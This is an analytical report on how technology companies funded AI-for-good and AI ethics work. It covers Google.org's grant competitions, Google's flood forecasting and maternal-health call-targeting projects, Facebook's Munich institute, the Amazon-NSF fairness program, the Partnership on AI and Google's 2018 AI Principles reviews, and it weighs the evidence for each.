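Full Fact and Google are still in contact, and Frankel hopes the company will fund the charity again. Google paid for the three years it had promised and for several more, and the tools are still in use, so what happened in 2025 does not make the 2019 grant a failure. The weakness was that Full Fact, whose job includes criticizing technology companies, had come to rely on them for over a third of its income.

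### Google.org's later competitions

The Impact Challenge appears to have been completed. The accounts of Full Fact, one of the winners, confirm that it was paid, but there is no similar public record for all twenty. Google.org then repeated the format several times, with more money.

In *Our commitment on using AI to accelerate progress on global development goals*, Manyika (2022) announced another $25 million for projects tied to the United Nations' development goals. A year later, Google.org chose 15 projects to receive the money over three years (Beasley, 2023, *Google awards $25M for AI projects to achieve global development goals*). One of them, the Kenyan nonprofit Jacaranda Health, got $1.4 million to improve a text message service that picks out urgent questions from pregnant women and new mothers and passes them to trained staff. Google offered each project up to $3 million in "cash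 support, technical assistance and Google Cloud credits," according to its *15 projects using AI to reach the UN’s Global Goals*. That wording leaves it unclear whether the credits count toward the $3 million, a point on which the 2019 announcement was clearer.

In March 2024 Google.org turned to generative AI with a new six-month accelerator that gave 21 nonprofits more than $20 million, along with training and coaching (Lewin, 2024, *21 nonprofits join our first generative AI accelerator*). Full Fact joined to build a tool that summarizes health misinformation, and Quill.org to build one that coaches students in reading and writing. Carter (2025) announced a second group of 20 organizations, with $30 million, in *Here's the next cohort of the Google.org Accelerator*.

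Two more competitions opened in February 2026. In the first, Google offered $30 million for AI in science, covering health, disaster resilience and the environment (Google, 2026). In October it awarded $36 million to 17 organizations (Johnson, 2026, *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs*), an average of about $2.1 million, which is well above the 2019 level. The second, also worth $30 million, funds nonprofits, universities and social enterprises to help governments improve public services with AI. Google.org presents the chosen recipients in *Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge*.

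Google's program has grown. By the end of 2024, Google.org had provided more than $265 million for using AI on social problems, according to its *Impact Report 2025* (2025). That is over ten times the original prize money, and it predates the latest competitions. Google also set up a $120 million fund for AI education and training. Like Microsoft's Elevate, the fund teaches people to use the kind of product the company sells.

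The competitions have also moved closer to Google's products. In 2019 applicants could propose any kind of AI, and most planned to use free, open-source software. The accelerators are open only to projects with generative AI, and the government competition is for generative AI or AI agents. Carter cites one success from the first accelerator, a career guidance tool that the nonprofit Tabiya built with Gemini, Google's own model. Restricting a competition to generative AI gives charities no reason to choose a simpler method, even though Google's first lesson from the 2,602 applications was that a simpler method is sometimes better.

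### A third of the time at half the cost

Google.org often cites as evidence that its AI grants work the claim that AI lets grantees reach their goals in a third of the time at half the cost. The claim began as a more modest forecast in September 2022, when Manyika wrote that, based on what Google had learned so far, grantees could cut "in half the time or cost" of achieving their goals. By March 2024, Lewin was writing that recipients reported needing one third of the time and nearly half the cost. The *Impact Report 2025* put the average saving at over two-thirds of the time and half the cost.

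The figure comes from the grantees themselves. According to the methodology page at the end of the *Impact Report 2025*, Google.org drew on its internal records, self-reporting by the organizations it supports and other direct communication with them. The page does not give the number of grantees who answered, the question they answered, the spread behind the average or the baseline they compared their projects with.

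That last omission matters most because a grantee can count the months and money a project took, but to work out the saving it also has to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI, which nobody observed. For some projects the comparison hardly makes sense. WattTime, for example, would not have tried to monitor the world's power plants by hand at twice the cost.

The grantees also received much more than AI. Google.org gave Wadhwani AI $2 million and the full-time work of nine employees for six months, equal to four and a half years of one skilled person's time. An organization with that much help should finish sooner, whatever technology it uses. Grantees who hope for another grant also have a reason to give their funder an optimistic estimate, even in good faith.

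Wadhwani AI's own results have a similar problem. Its app, CottonAce, identifies and counts the pests in a farmer's photograph and advises whether to spray. Google.org reports that since the app's release farmers' profits have risen by 20% and their pesticide use has fallen by 25%. But it describes no comparison with farmers who did not have the app, which would help separate the app's effect from yearly changes in cotton prices, weather and pest numbers. The farmer in Google.org's example also used pheromone traps, so even in that case it's hard to tell how much the app contributed.

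The better evidence for CottonAce is that India's government built the models into its National Pest Surveillance System, which tracks pests across 50 crops. A government can adopt a bad tool, but this decision was made by someone other than the developer or the funder, and it means the project can continue without Google.

The time and cost figure could be true, but it is too vague to support a general claim about AI and charities. Software that sorts thousands of documents or photographs can easily save two-thirds of the time on that task, and some grantees may save more. Because an average can hide failures, it would be more informative to know how many of the twenty projects fell into each of the three groups that Fuller described in 2019.

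Google.org has made some progress on evaluation. In 2024 it began to fund groups of organizations working on the same problem, which it calls AI Collaboratives, starting with food security and wildfires. It brought in IDinsight, a nonprofit that specializes in evaluation, to study whether these groups measurably improve food security and wildfire resilience. Those outcomes are much better measures than grantees' own estimates of the time they saved. IDinsight is not fully independent of Google.org, though, because it was also one of the 21 nonprofits in the 2024 accelerator.

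## Google's flood warnings and maternal health project

Google paid charities to work on social problems through the AI Impact Challenge, and it also had its own researchers work on them. Two of the researchers' projects have some of the strongest records from these years, and both led to randomized field trials. One forecasts floods, and the other helped ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit, choose which pregnant women and new mothers its health workers should phone.

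### How the flood forecasts work

The flood project began in 2018 with a pilot in Patna, the capital of the Indian state of Bihar. The early system depended on river gauges, which measure the water's height or flow. *Evaluating the Impact of a Flood Forecasting Initiative* (Jagnani, Nevo and Pande, 2021) reports that the government supplied the readings and Google used its own elevation maps to simulate where the water would spread. This method doesn't work for rivers without gauges, and many of the countries most vulnerable to floods have the fewest gauges.

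The current system uses two models. The first forecasts how much water will flow in a river over the next seven days, based on rainfall, temperature and fixed features of the surrounding land such as its slope and soil. The second uses that forecast to predict which areas will flood and how deep the water will be.

The first model was the main advance. Hydrologists usually have to adjust a model to each river using long records of its flow. Google instead trained a single model on thousands of gauged rivers so that it could learn how rain turns into flow on many kinds of land. It can then estimate the flow of an ungauged river from its weather and terrain. Google's Sella Nevo told Fortune (2020) that hydrologists had assumed this kind of generalization was impossible. He said the model did better on rivers that weren't in its training data than classical models designed for those rivers.

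The best-known test of Google's model was released as a preprint, *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023), and published in *Nature* in 2024. It compared the model with the Global Flood Awareness System, the leading global system at the time. For extreme floods on rivers without gauges, Google's forecasts up to five days ahead were about as reliable as the other system's same-day estimates, or better. Some of the paper's authors worked at the European weather centre that provides the computing for the other system, which makes the result more credible.

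*An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally* (Cohen, 2024) reports that by November 2024 a new version was as accurate seven days ahead as the old one had been five days ahead. Google had nearly tripled the number of gauges in the training data, to almost 16,000, and added an AI weather forecast. The European centre has since developed its own machine learning model, and the paper describing it, *AIFL* (2026), treats Google's model as a strong benchmark.

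Forecasts are hard to check where there is no gauge, so Google looks for flooding in satellite radar images from times when the model calculated an unusually high flow. Because the satellite passes only every 12 days and misses many floods, Google also accepts a location if a similar one nearby has passed the test.

### Flash floods

In March 2026 Google added forecasts of flash floods in cities, up to 24 hours ahead. Cities rarely have sensors for such floods, so there was no historical record to train a model on. Google used Gemini to extract 2.6 million records of floods, with their places and times, from more than 5 million news reports from a 20-year period.

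*Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) evaluated the model by its precision, the share of alerts that matched a reported flood, and its recall, the share of major floods it predicted. The US National Weather Service's flash flood warnings had a precision of 44% and a recall of 22% in the same test. Google's model did about as well in many of the countries that flood most often.

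That is impressive for countries without weather radar, but the standard is low. A forecaster with 22% recall misses nearly four in five major floods. The true precision is higher than the test suggests, since newspapers don't report every flood and a manual check found that many apparent false alarms were real floods. The test may also be unfair to the Weather Service, because Zlydenko and Cohen had to convert its warnings to their own model's 24-hour periods and 20-by-20-kilometer squares. An alert for such a square can cover most of a city without showing which streets will flood. Many African countries had too few recorded disasters to estimate recall.

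### Why Google gives both 700 million and 2 billion

Google's coverage figures have grown quickly, but they don't all measure the same thing. The 2021 figure comes from WorldPop, which supplies population data for the forecasts, and the 2023 figure comes from Google's *Helping more people stay safe with flood forecasting*.

| Date | Countries | People covered | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
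| 2021 | India and Bangladesh | 245 million | People living in regions with forecasts |
| May 2023 | 80 | 460 million | People living in areas with river forecasts |
| November 2024 | 100 | 700 million | People living where Google had validated its river forecasts |
| March 2026 | 150 | 2 billion | People covered for "the most significant" river floods |

In 2024 Google already had forecasts for 150 countries, but it had not validated many of them and intended those for experts. The 2 billion figure includes all 150 countries and applies only to the largest floods, so some of the additional 1.3 billion people may get a forecast of a disaster but not of an ordinary flood. Zlydenko and Cohen don't say how many of the added locations Google has validated.

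Readers could easily miss the qualification in Google Research's *Flood Forecasting*, which describes the 2 billion as living "in areas at risk for significant flood events." The phrase sounds like a description of where they live rather than a limit on the forecasts. *Ask a Scientist* (Hunt, 2026), an interview on Google's blog, omits the qualification. Both figures can be correct, but they don't show that the same service nearly tripled its coverage in 16 months.

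### Who gets a warning, and whether it helps

All of these figures count people who live in areas with flood forecasts. Those people benefit only if they receive the warning in time and can act on it. Google sends alerts through Search, Maps and Android phones, but a 2019 survey of 81 flood-affected villages in Bihar found that only about one in five respondents used a smartphone.

In an early study by Google and Yale in the Ganges-Brahmaputra basin, 70% of the people who received an alert got it before the water arrived, and 65% of the households that received one took action, the news site TechYes reported. Both percentages exclude people who never got an alert.

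A larger randomized trial in Bihar addressed that problem. Google's alerts went to phones in all 319 participating panchayats, local councils that each cover a few villages. In 160 of them, trained volunteers also spread the warnings by loudspeaker, phone and door-to-door visits. A survey of 634 households after the 2022 flood season found that those in areas with volunteers received 2.37 more alerts on average, an increase of 290%, according to J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*. They were also 46.5% more likely to get an alert before the water came.

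By the same numbers, households without volunteers received about 0.8 alerts each over the season. Google's system therefore did not guarantee a warning to the households it covered, and much of the improvement came from people with loudspeakers.

The trial's results on preparation, income, illness and deaths are not yet out. *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool* (Jagnani and Pande, 2019), the trial's registry entry, dates from October 2019 and still listed the trial as ongoing when it was last updated in September 2025. Both groups had Google's alerts, so even good results would mainly show the value of volunteers. The trial can't show how much the forecasts help compared with having none.

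Aid groups also use the forecasts to decide when to send people money. In 2024 the charity GiveDirectly used them in Kogi, a Nigerian state that floods often. It gave $105 each to about 3,250 people in the weeks before the flood peaked on October 21, and to another 1,400 three days after the peak, according to GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025). All 53 communities it had chosen flooded. Residents helped set the payment triggers, and their daily checks of the water caught some early flooding that the forecasts alone might have missed.

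GiveDirectly reported that recipients' weekly incomes more than doubled and that the share facing food shortages fell from 97% to 7%. Hunt's interview includes the income figure and a 90% fall in food insecurity in an answer about how Google's flood tool helps communities. But GiveDirectly describes no comparison group, and recipients got a second payment of $210. Their median income was about $3 a week, so the two payments together came to roughly two years' income. The money is a much more likely explanation for these results than the forecast.

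There is better evidence that the timing of the money matters. A randomized trial in northeast Nigeria compared giving households cash before a flood with giving it afterwards. The International Rescue Committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners* reports that households paid early did more to prepare, such as harvesting crops or evacuating, and resorted less to measures like skipping meals. Paying early requires a forecast, though not necessarily Google's, and every household in the trial got warnings. The work is also small in scale so far. Context reported that Google gave $4.6 million to expand it in Nigeria, with payments planned for 7,500 people.

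### Choosing which mothers to call

ARMMAN sends automated voice messages about health to women during pregnancy and for a year after birth. About 90% of the women live below the international poverty line. Around 22% drop out within three months, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026). A call from a health worker can persuade a woman to keep listening, but ARMMAN has far too few workers to call everyone.

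Google supported the project with researchers and with grants from Google.org. The team first tried to predict who would drop out, but this produced a long list of women at risk without showing which of them a call would help, or when. They then used a method called a restless multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler who has many slot machines and can play only a few at a time. "Restless" means the machines keep changing even when nobody plays them, just as the women's listening habits change without a call.

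Each week the model classifies each woman as "engaging" if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and as "not engaging" otherwise. It estimates how likely she is to change state with and without a call from a health worker. It then calculates her Whittle index, the smallest imaginary reward for not calling her that would make not calling as good a choice as calling. This score is high for a woman who would probably start listening again only after a call, and low for one who would probably do so by herself. Health workers call the women with the highest scores.

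Few women in ARMMAN's records had ever received such a call, so there was little data on any individual. The researchers sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 groups with similar listening patterns, and assigned each new woman to a group using details such as her age, education and income. This also required little computing, because ARMMAN only had to look up one of 80 scores, two for each group.

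*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports a seven-week test of the system on 23,003 women, randomly divided into three groups. The researchers compared the number of women listening each week with the number at the start and added up the losses, which they called engagement drops.

| Group | Women | Calls from ARMMAN | Engagement drops prevented |
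| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model chose whom to call | 7,668 | About 225 a week | 622 (32.0%) |
| Calls in order of enrollment | 7,668 | About 225 a week | 101 (5.2%) |
| No extra calls | 7,667 | None | Baseline, with 1,944 drops |

Calls chosen by the model gained about one extra week of listening for every two and a half calls, compared with one for every 16 calls made in order of enrollment. The model's advantage over no calls was statistically significant (p = 0.044). The comparison with calls made in order of enrollment is more important because it isolates the value of the model's choices. That difference was large but not significant at the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.098).

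A later trial with 9,000 women tested a version trained to make good choices about calls rather than accurate predictions of behavior. It reduced engagement drops by 31% compared with no calls. The older version reduced them by only 10% in this trial, even though a larger share of the women could get calls. The new version was worth developing, but the older version's 32% reduction in the first trial may have been partly luck.

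ARMMAN used the system from April 2022, and Verma and colleagues write that it benefited more than 350,000 mothers. But ARMMAN could call only a small share of the women each week, so most of the 350,000 were probably women the model considered rather than women who got a call because of it. Google's flood coverage figure has the same problem.

### Whether the calls improved health

In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) examined whether the calls changed women's health behavior and knowledge. They ran a randomized trial with 34,453 women and later surveyed about 1,550 of them, using 23 questions and interviewers who didn't know which group a woman was in. The researchers emphasize three improvements among women who enrolled in the first two months of the trial. The share still taking calcium after delivery was 30.6% with calls and 24.4% without (p = 0.041). For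 iron, the shares were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). Scores for knowing the baby's birth weight were also higher with calls (p = 0.008). The survey found no significant difference among women who enrolled in the third month.

This is weak evidence. The iron result is significant only at the 10% level, and with 23 questions, about two would reach that level by chance, in either direction. The researchers also excluded women in the treatment group who never answered the health worker's call, but could not exclude similar women in the control group. They matched women with similar scores, which probably corrects only part of the problem. Because the control group got no calls, any benefit could come from the calls themselves rather than from the model's selections.

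Verma and colleagues nevertheless write that the research "confirmed" that more listening improves health behavior. It would be fairer to say that the model helped ARMMAN keep more women listening, but its effect on their health is still unclear. Even so, few AI for good projects have tested their results this carefully, and the team published enough detail for others to find the weaknesses.

### Why the projects lasted

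Google employed researchers on both projects who could keep working on a problem for years, whereas IBM's volunteers moved on when a project ended. The work was also good science that the researchers could publish, which gave them a reason to stay with projects that earned no money. The flood research led to a paper in *Nature*, and ARMMAN's lack of data forced the team to solve problems that earlier bandit researchers had avoided by making simplifying assumptions.

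Running costs were probably low too. The flood system uses publicly available weather data and one global model, so adding a country doesn't require new sensors. Google has also released the code for its river model. *How governments and organizations are leveraging Google's AI breakthroughs for crisis resilience* (Matias, 2026) reports that the Czech weather service has built a way for national agencies to use the model in their usual software.

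The two projects differ most in their connection to Google's products. Flood warnings give people a reason to use Search, Maps and Android, and Google can deliver them without a charity to maintain the software. The flood models are now also part of Google Earth AI, a collection that Google offers to businesses as well as aid groups. The ARMMAN system had no comparable place in a Google product. The project ended in the summer of 2025 after five years, and Verma and colleagues don't say whether ARMMAN still uses the software.

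## Company money for universities and the Partnership on AI

Google had its own researchers build the flood and maternal health projects, while other companies paid outsiders to study the ethics of AI. Facebook gave money to a university, Amazon shared the cost of research grants with the US government, and a group of large companies set up a nonprofit called the Partnership on AI. In each case, the people examining the industry depended partly on its money.

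### Facebook's grant to Munich

In January 2019 Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich (TUM) $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. In *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, Quiñonero Candela (2019) described the institute as an independent research center and named its director, Christoph Lütge, who already held a chair in business ethics at the university. Facebook would also offer an "industry perspective" on research proposals. In its announcement, TUM described the money as a gift without further specifications.

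The grant came ten months after the Cambridge Analytica story, and critics connected the two. The German news site Netzpolitik, in *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, called the grant successful marketing, while Lütge called it a "win-win situation." Times Higher Education reported in *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019) that the grant had set off a debate about ethics washing.

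Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, then asked the state government for the wording of the contract. The science ministry replied in July 2019 that it did not have the text, according to Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019). Relying on what the university had told it, the ministry nevertheless stated that Facebook could have no influence on the research. It also pointed to the university's codes of conduct and a planned international advisory board.

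The reported terms were less generous than the announcement suggested. Facebook would pay $1.5 million first and could then stop without giving reasons, and it required that Lütge head the institute. These details need some caution because they come from Knowledge (XXG), a copy of a Wikipedia article that cites a German press report about a "secret contract." If they are right, Facebook committed only a fifth of the money. The institute could publish what it liked, but it would have known that the other $6 million depended on Facebook's goodwill.

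The five-year term of Facebook's Munich grant ended around the start of 2024. The documents from 2019 can't show whether Facebook kept its promise to pay every installment, what the institute produced with the money, or who has funded it since.

### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

Amazon helped fund research on fairness in AI through a grant program run by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a large government funder of university research. Amazon and the NSF each intended to contribute about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021).

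NSF called for proposals to its Amazon-backed Fairness in AI program in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and made awards in 2020, 2021 and 2022. Amazon Science counted 13 projects in the last round. ExecutiveBiz's *NSF Makes 11 Research Project Grants Under Amazon-Backed Fairness in AI Program* described grants to nine universities in an earlier round. For the last round, NSF (2021) set project budgets at $600,000 to $1 million, so the 13 projects should have cost between $7.8 million and $13 million in total, which is plausible for a $20 million program.

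Amazon's share is harder to confirm than NSF's because the award budgets on NSF's website include only the agency's portion, according to its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*.

NSF stated in the program description that Amazon had no part in choosing the projects, and Henry Kautz of NSF confirmed this to Nextgov. This is much better protection than a company's promise not to interfere, because the people choosing the projects didn't work for Amazon. But AIwire (2019) reported that skeptics still worried about Amazon, Facebook and Google having too much influence over the rules for fair AI, in which Amazon clearly had a stake.

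The skeptics could have pointed to NSF's own description of the program, in which the funded projects were supposed to bring about "broadened acceptance of AI systems." A researcher who thought that some systems should not exist could still apply, but would be arguing against the program's stated purpose. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* also presented it as an advantage that companies could quickly apply research based on real-world data and systems. One aim of the 2022 awards was to make speech recognition more accessible, and Prem Natarajan, the Amazon executive who welcomed them, worked on the voice assistant Alexa.

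None of this shows that Amazon steered the program. NSF has its own reasons to want American AI to succeed, and better speech recognition would help people whose speech current systems recognize poorly. But NSF's control over which proposals were selected doesn't rule out that Amazon influenced the call for proposals.

NSF published abstracts of the projects, which describe what researchers planned to do rather than what they found. The program has no single product comparable to Microsoft's MegaDetector by which to judge it. It appears to have ended after its third round, since the archived first call, NSF (2019), lists the 2021 call as the latest version. It probably counts as completed but not renewed.

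### Ten years of the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined as an early funder. Its partners include companies, universities, charities and news organizations. It holds meetings, does research and publishes guidance, but it cannot make partners follow that guidance.

The Partnership on AI is a tax-exempt nonprofit and has to publish its accounts, so its finances are much easier to follow than those of a team inside a company. The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*.

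| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

Most of the founders' money arrived before the Partnership could spend it. The Partnership then ran a deficit five years in a row and used up more than half its reserves. A rise of about $2.5 million in contributions brought it back into surplus in 2024. Its income over the eight years averaged about $7.5 million a year, which is small for an organization backed by several of the world's richest companies.

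The Partnership's staff shrank from 38 employees in 2020 to 28 in 2024, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* filings published in 2023 and 2026. Both figures count everyone it employed during the year, so they may overstate its size at any one time. Membership grew over the same period, from a little over 100 partners to 128 in 16 countries, according to the Partnership's *Annual report 24* (2025). By July 2026 it had more than 150 partners, according to a press release reposted by the radio station KBEW 98 Country.

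The Partnership has published a lot. Its anniversary page, *Progress Through Partnership*, lists an incident database with more than 1,000 reports of AI failures, guidance on documenting machine learning systems, and a 2023 framework for labeling and responsibly using AI-generated media. The Partnership also credits conversations at its 2019 meeting with inspiring the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a separate body that works to show where images and other media came from.

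Cases where this work changed what a company did are harder to find. The best candidate is from 2022, when Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership's recommendations on hiring the workers who label data for AI. Meta cited the Partnership's publication norms when it released a language model that year, but this is weaker evidence because a company can cite guidance that supports what it already planned to do. By 2025, 18 organizations had submitted case studies on how they used the media framework, according to the Partnership's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The case studies show that these organizations engaged with the guidance, but each one was describing its own conduct.

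### Why Access Now left

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, Access Now complained that the role of civil society groups was shrinking. It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult such groups systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance and had concluded that the Partnership would never support one.

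The first complaint is about whether the Partnership worked, and the second is about whether an organization that seeks agreement between activists and the companies they criticize can ever call for a ban when some of its members sold facial recognition. Access Now had probably seen this coming. When it joined, it wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethics was not sufficient as a policy tool without binding safeguards.

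Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, responded in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). She said that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had been running programs for only two years. She saw early signs of progress, such as Facebook and Microsoft joining a competition to detect deepfakes. She also said that work on fairness had influenced companies internally, but she declined to name them, so outsiders could not check her claim. The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition but had taken no position on it. Lyons said it chose its issues case by case, based on where it could have the most effect.

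The request for more time was reasonable in 2020, and the DeepMind case gives it some support. But Access Now may not have been the only group to leave. VentureBeat named Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation as members in 2020, and none of them is on the partner list in the 2025 annual report. If they left, their reasons could be ordinary. The American Civil Liberties Union and the AI Now Institute, which have both criticized the industry, are still on the list.

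### What the money can influence

The Partnership has rules to protect its independence. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, its main company funding can't be earmarked for a particular project. Companies and nonprofits have equal numbers of board seats, and directors don't decide what a study concludes. These rules address the crudest kind of influence, a funder changing a finding it dislikes. Access Now did not accuse any company of doing that.

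Critics worry mostly that funders influence which questions get asked, and the rules do less to prevent this. The board approves the overall research agenda, and companies hold half of its seats. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft chaired it from 2017 until at least 2023. Quiñonero Candela, who announced the Munich grant for Facebook, was a director for the first five years, and Amazon's Natarajan joined later. A small group of executives was thus involved in several of the industry's efforts to fund scrutiny of itself.

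The Partnership's choice of subjects gives the critics some support. In 2020 it publicly opposed an algorithm that the US Bureau of Prisons was using to help decide which prisoners to release. It took no similar public position on facial recognition, which Amazon and Microsoft sold, although both had paused sales to police that June. Lyons told VentureBeat that the Partnership had done no research on whether AI concentrates power in the hands of tech companies.

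Company money is only one possible explanation for the Partnership on AI's avoidance of divisive subjects. A body that needs broad agreement will avoid such subjects whoever funds it, and half the Partnership's board came from nonprofits. The Partnership did later publish guidelines on sharing AI's economic benefits in 2023. Separating the two explanations would require knowing which projects the staff proposed and the board turned down.

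The Partnership now depends less on companies than it did at the start. Companies provided 53% of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropy 47%. In May 2026 it received another $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders (Partnership on AI, 2026). All six original company funders and OpenAI are still partners, but the 2025 partner list does not include Anthropic.

The Partnership's latest work is closer to what Access Now had asked for. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the Partnership reviewed more than 150 documents to assess how well 13 developers of large AI models report on the effects of their products, including usage and incidents. In July 2026 it announced an annual report on whether responsible AI commitments produce results, and a public database that will open in spring 2027. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said of the field,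 "What it lacks is proof." But the database will rely on organizations to describe their own actions, and partners are helping to pay for it, so the main test will be whether the annual report names a funder that has broken a commitment.

### Whether fixed terms helped

These cases only modestly support the idea that companies keep written, fixed-term agreements more reliably than open-ended promises. Amazon's program ran for all three planned rounds and then stopped. The Partnership had no end date and has lasted ten years. Munich had a written contract and a five-year term, but neither would have guaranteed the rest of the money if Facebook could leave after the first payment.

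A fixed term makes a promise easier to check. NSF published its calls and awards, so a missed round would have been obvious, and Amazon would have had to explain itself to a federal agency that was contributing the same amount. Full Fact could similarly check its grant from Google, but no single recipient of AI for Earth's money could have noticed if some of the promised total never arrived.

The drawback of a fixed-term commitment is that the company has met it when the term ends, even if the work still needs money. Full Fact had this problem when Google's later grants ended. The Partnership on AI relies on many funders who each give every year. That funding is formally less certain, but the Partnership can survive the loss of any one funder.

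## Google's 2018 AI Principles and the staff who applied them

Google's AI Principles, published in June 2018, were supposed to have more force than the work of researchers funded by Facebook, Amazon and the Partnership on AI, who could criticize a product but not stop it. Google publicly promised not to build certain kinds of AI and assigned a team of employees to check its products against the principles.

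### From Project Maven to a list of exclusions

Google's part in Project Maven was to use machine learning to identify and classify objects in military imagery (*When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Business Law Today, 2026). In April 2018 employees began signing a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work. More than 4,000 had signed by June (*Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*, Digital Trends). Outside researchers also published an open letter, quoted in Fortune, that warned of a "dangerous alliance" between one country's military and an industry that holds personal data on people everywhere. Some employees resigned, though accounts of the number range from several to dozens.

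Google let the contract expire, and the software company Palantir took over the work. The contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

On June 7, 2018, Google published seven objectives for its AI, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. Below them was a list of four applications it would not pursue:

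- Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks.
- Weapons, and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people."
- Surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms."
- AI with a purpose that conflicts with international law or human rights.

Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern research, products and business decisions. The headline of Kelleher (2018) was *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, and the word "vague" had some basis. The item on overall harm was a cost-benefit test rather than a ban, and Google didn't explain whose norms of surveillance it meant.

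The weapons clause may not have excluded Project Maven. Software that labels objects in a video does not itself injure anyone, and whether it "directly" facilitates an injury depends on what the military does with the labels. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In judging other uses, it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one. Eight years later, Google seems to have used that distinction to decide which Pentagon work to accept.

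The principles cost Google some business at first. Alex Turner, a research scientist who quit Google DeepMind over the company's military work, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that they led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract later in 2018. Google also lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been the only reason.

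### How the reviews worked

Google set up a Responsible Innovation team to run ethics reviews. The team grew to about 30 people under its founder, Jen Gennai. It was separate from Google's Ethical AI researchers, who published papers on the harms of AI, and it lasted far longer than the outside council that Google appointed in 2019 to advise on hard cases.

According to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), reviewers checked an early design against the law and the principles before a launch and looked for possible harms, such as unfair bias or misinformation. The product team could then make changes such as adding a safety filter or training the model further. Every generative AI project needed a review, and reviewers looked especially closely at areas such as health, finance, biometrics and government. Separate checks covered privacy, security and technical safety.

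Google describes two cases in which this process shaped a product. Testers found situations in which people might mistake Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, for a human, so Google limited how far Bard could refer to itself as a person. In the other case, which involved software that generates realistic pictures of people, reviewers weighed the danger of deepfakes against the benefit to small businesses that need cheap images. They agreed to release it with strict testing and filters.

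These were real changes, but both products still launched. Google carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, over twice as many as the year before. Like Salesforce's count, this number doesn't show how often reviewers refused something. Senior managers oversaw new and emerging issues, so the reviewers probably didn't have the final say on the most important products.

Five hundred reviews a year is about two every working day, a lot for 30 people. Either many reviews were brief or product teams did much of the work themselves. Google was already encouraging teams to do that with self-service guides, and it was moving the reviews into its ordinary system for managing business risks.

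Some parts of the company had their own review processes, which they coordinated with the central team. Google gives the example of Google Cloud, the division that sells computing to other organizations, including governments and armed forces. The people who applied the weapons clause to a military contract may well have worked for the division that stood to earn money from it.

That arrangement had caused friction by 2024. Nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, TIME reported. They believed Cloud was selling their technology to armed forces in breach of Google's principles. Google had won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, while the weapons clause was still in force. The clause may have allowed such a sale, since injury isn't the principal purpose of an ordinary cloud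 service, but the employees had evidently understood the promise more broadly.

### The team moves to trust and safety

Gennai left suddenly in January 2024. Google moved about 90% of the Responsible Innovation team into trust and safety, the group that deals with abuse of its services, and left the rest where they were, according to BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that the changes made employees question whether Google could still develop AI responsibly.

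Google explained its reasons later that year in an announcement, *Building for our AI future*. It was moving its responsible AI researchers to Google DeepMind so they would be closer to where the models are built. It was also investing more in AI testing by its trust and safety team, which had taken in the other responsibility teams. Google said the changes would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level."

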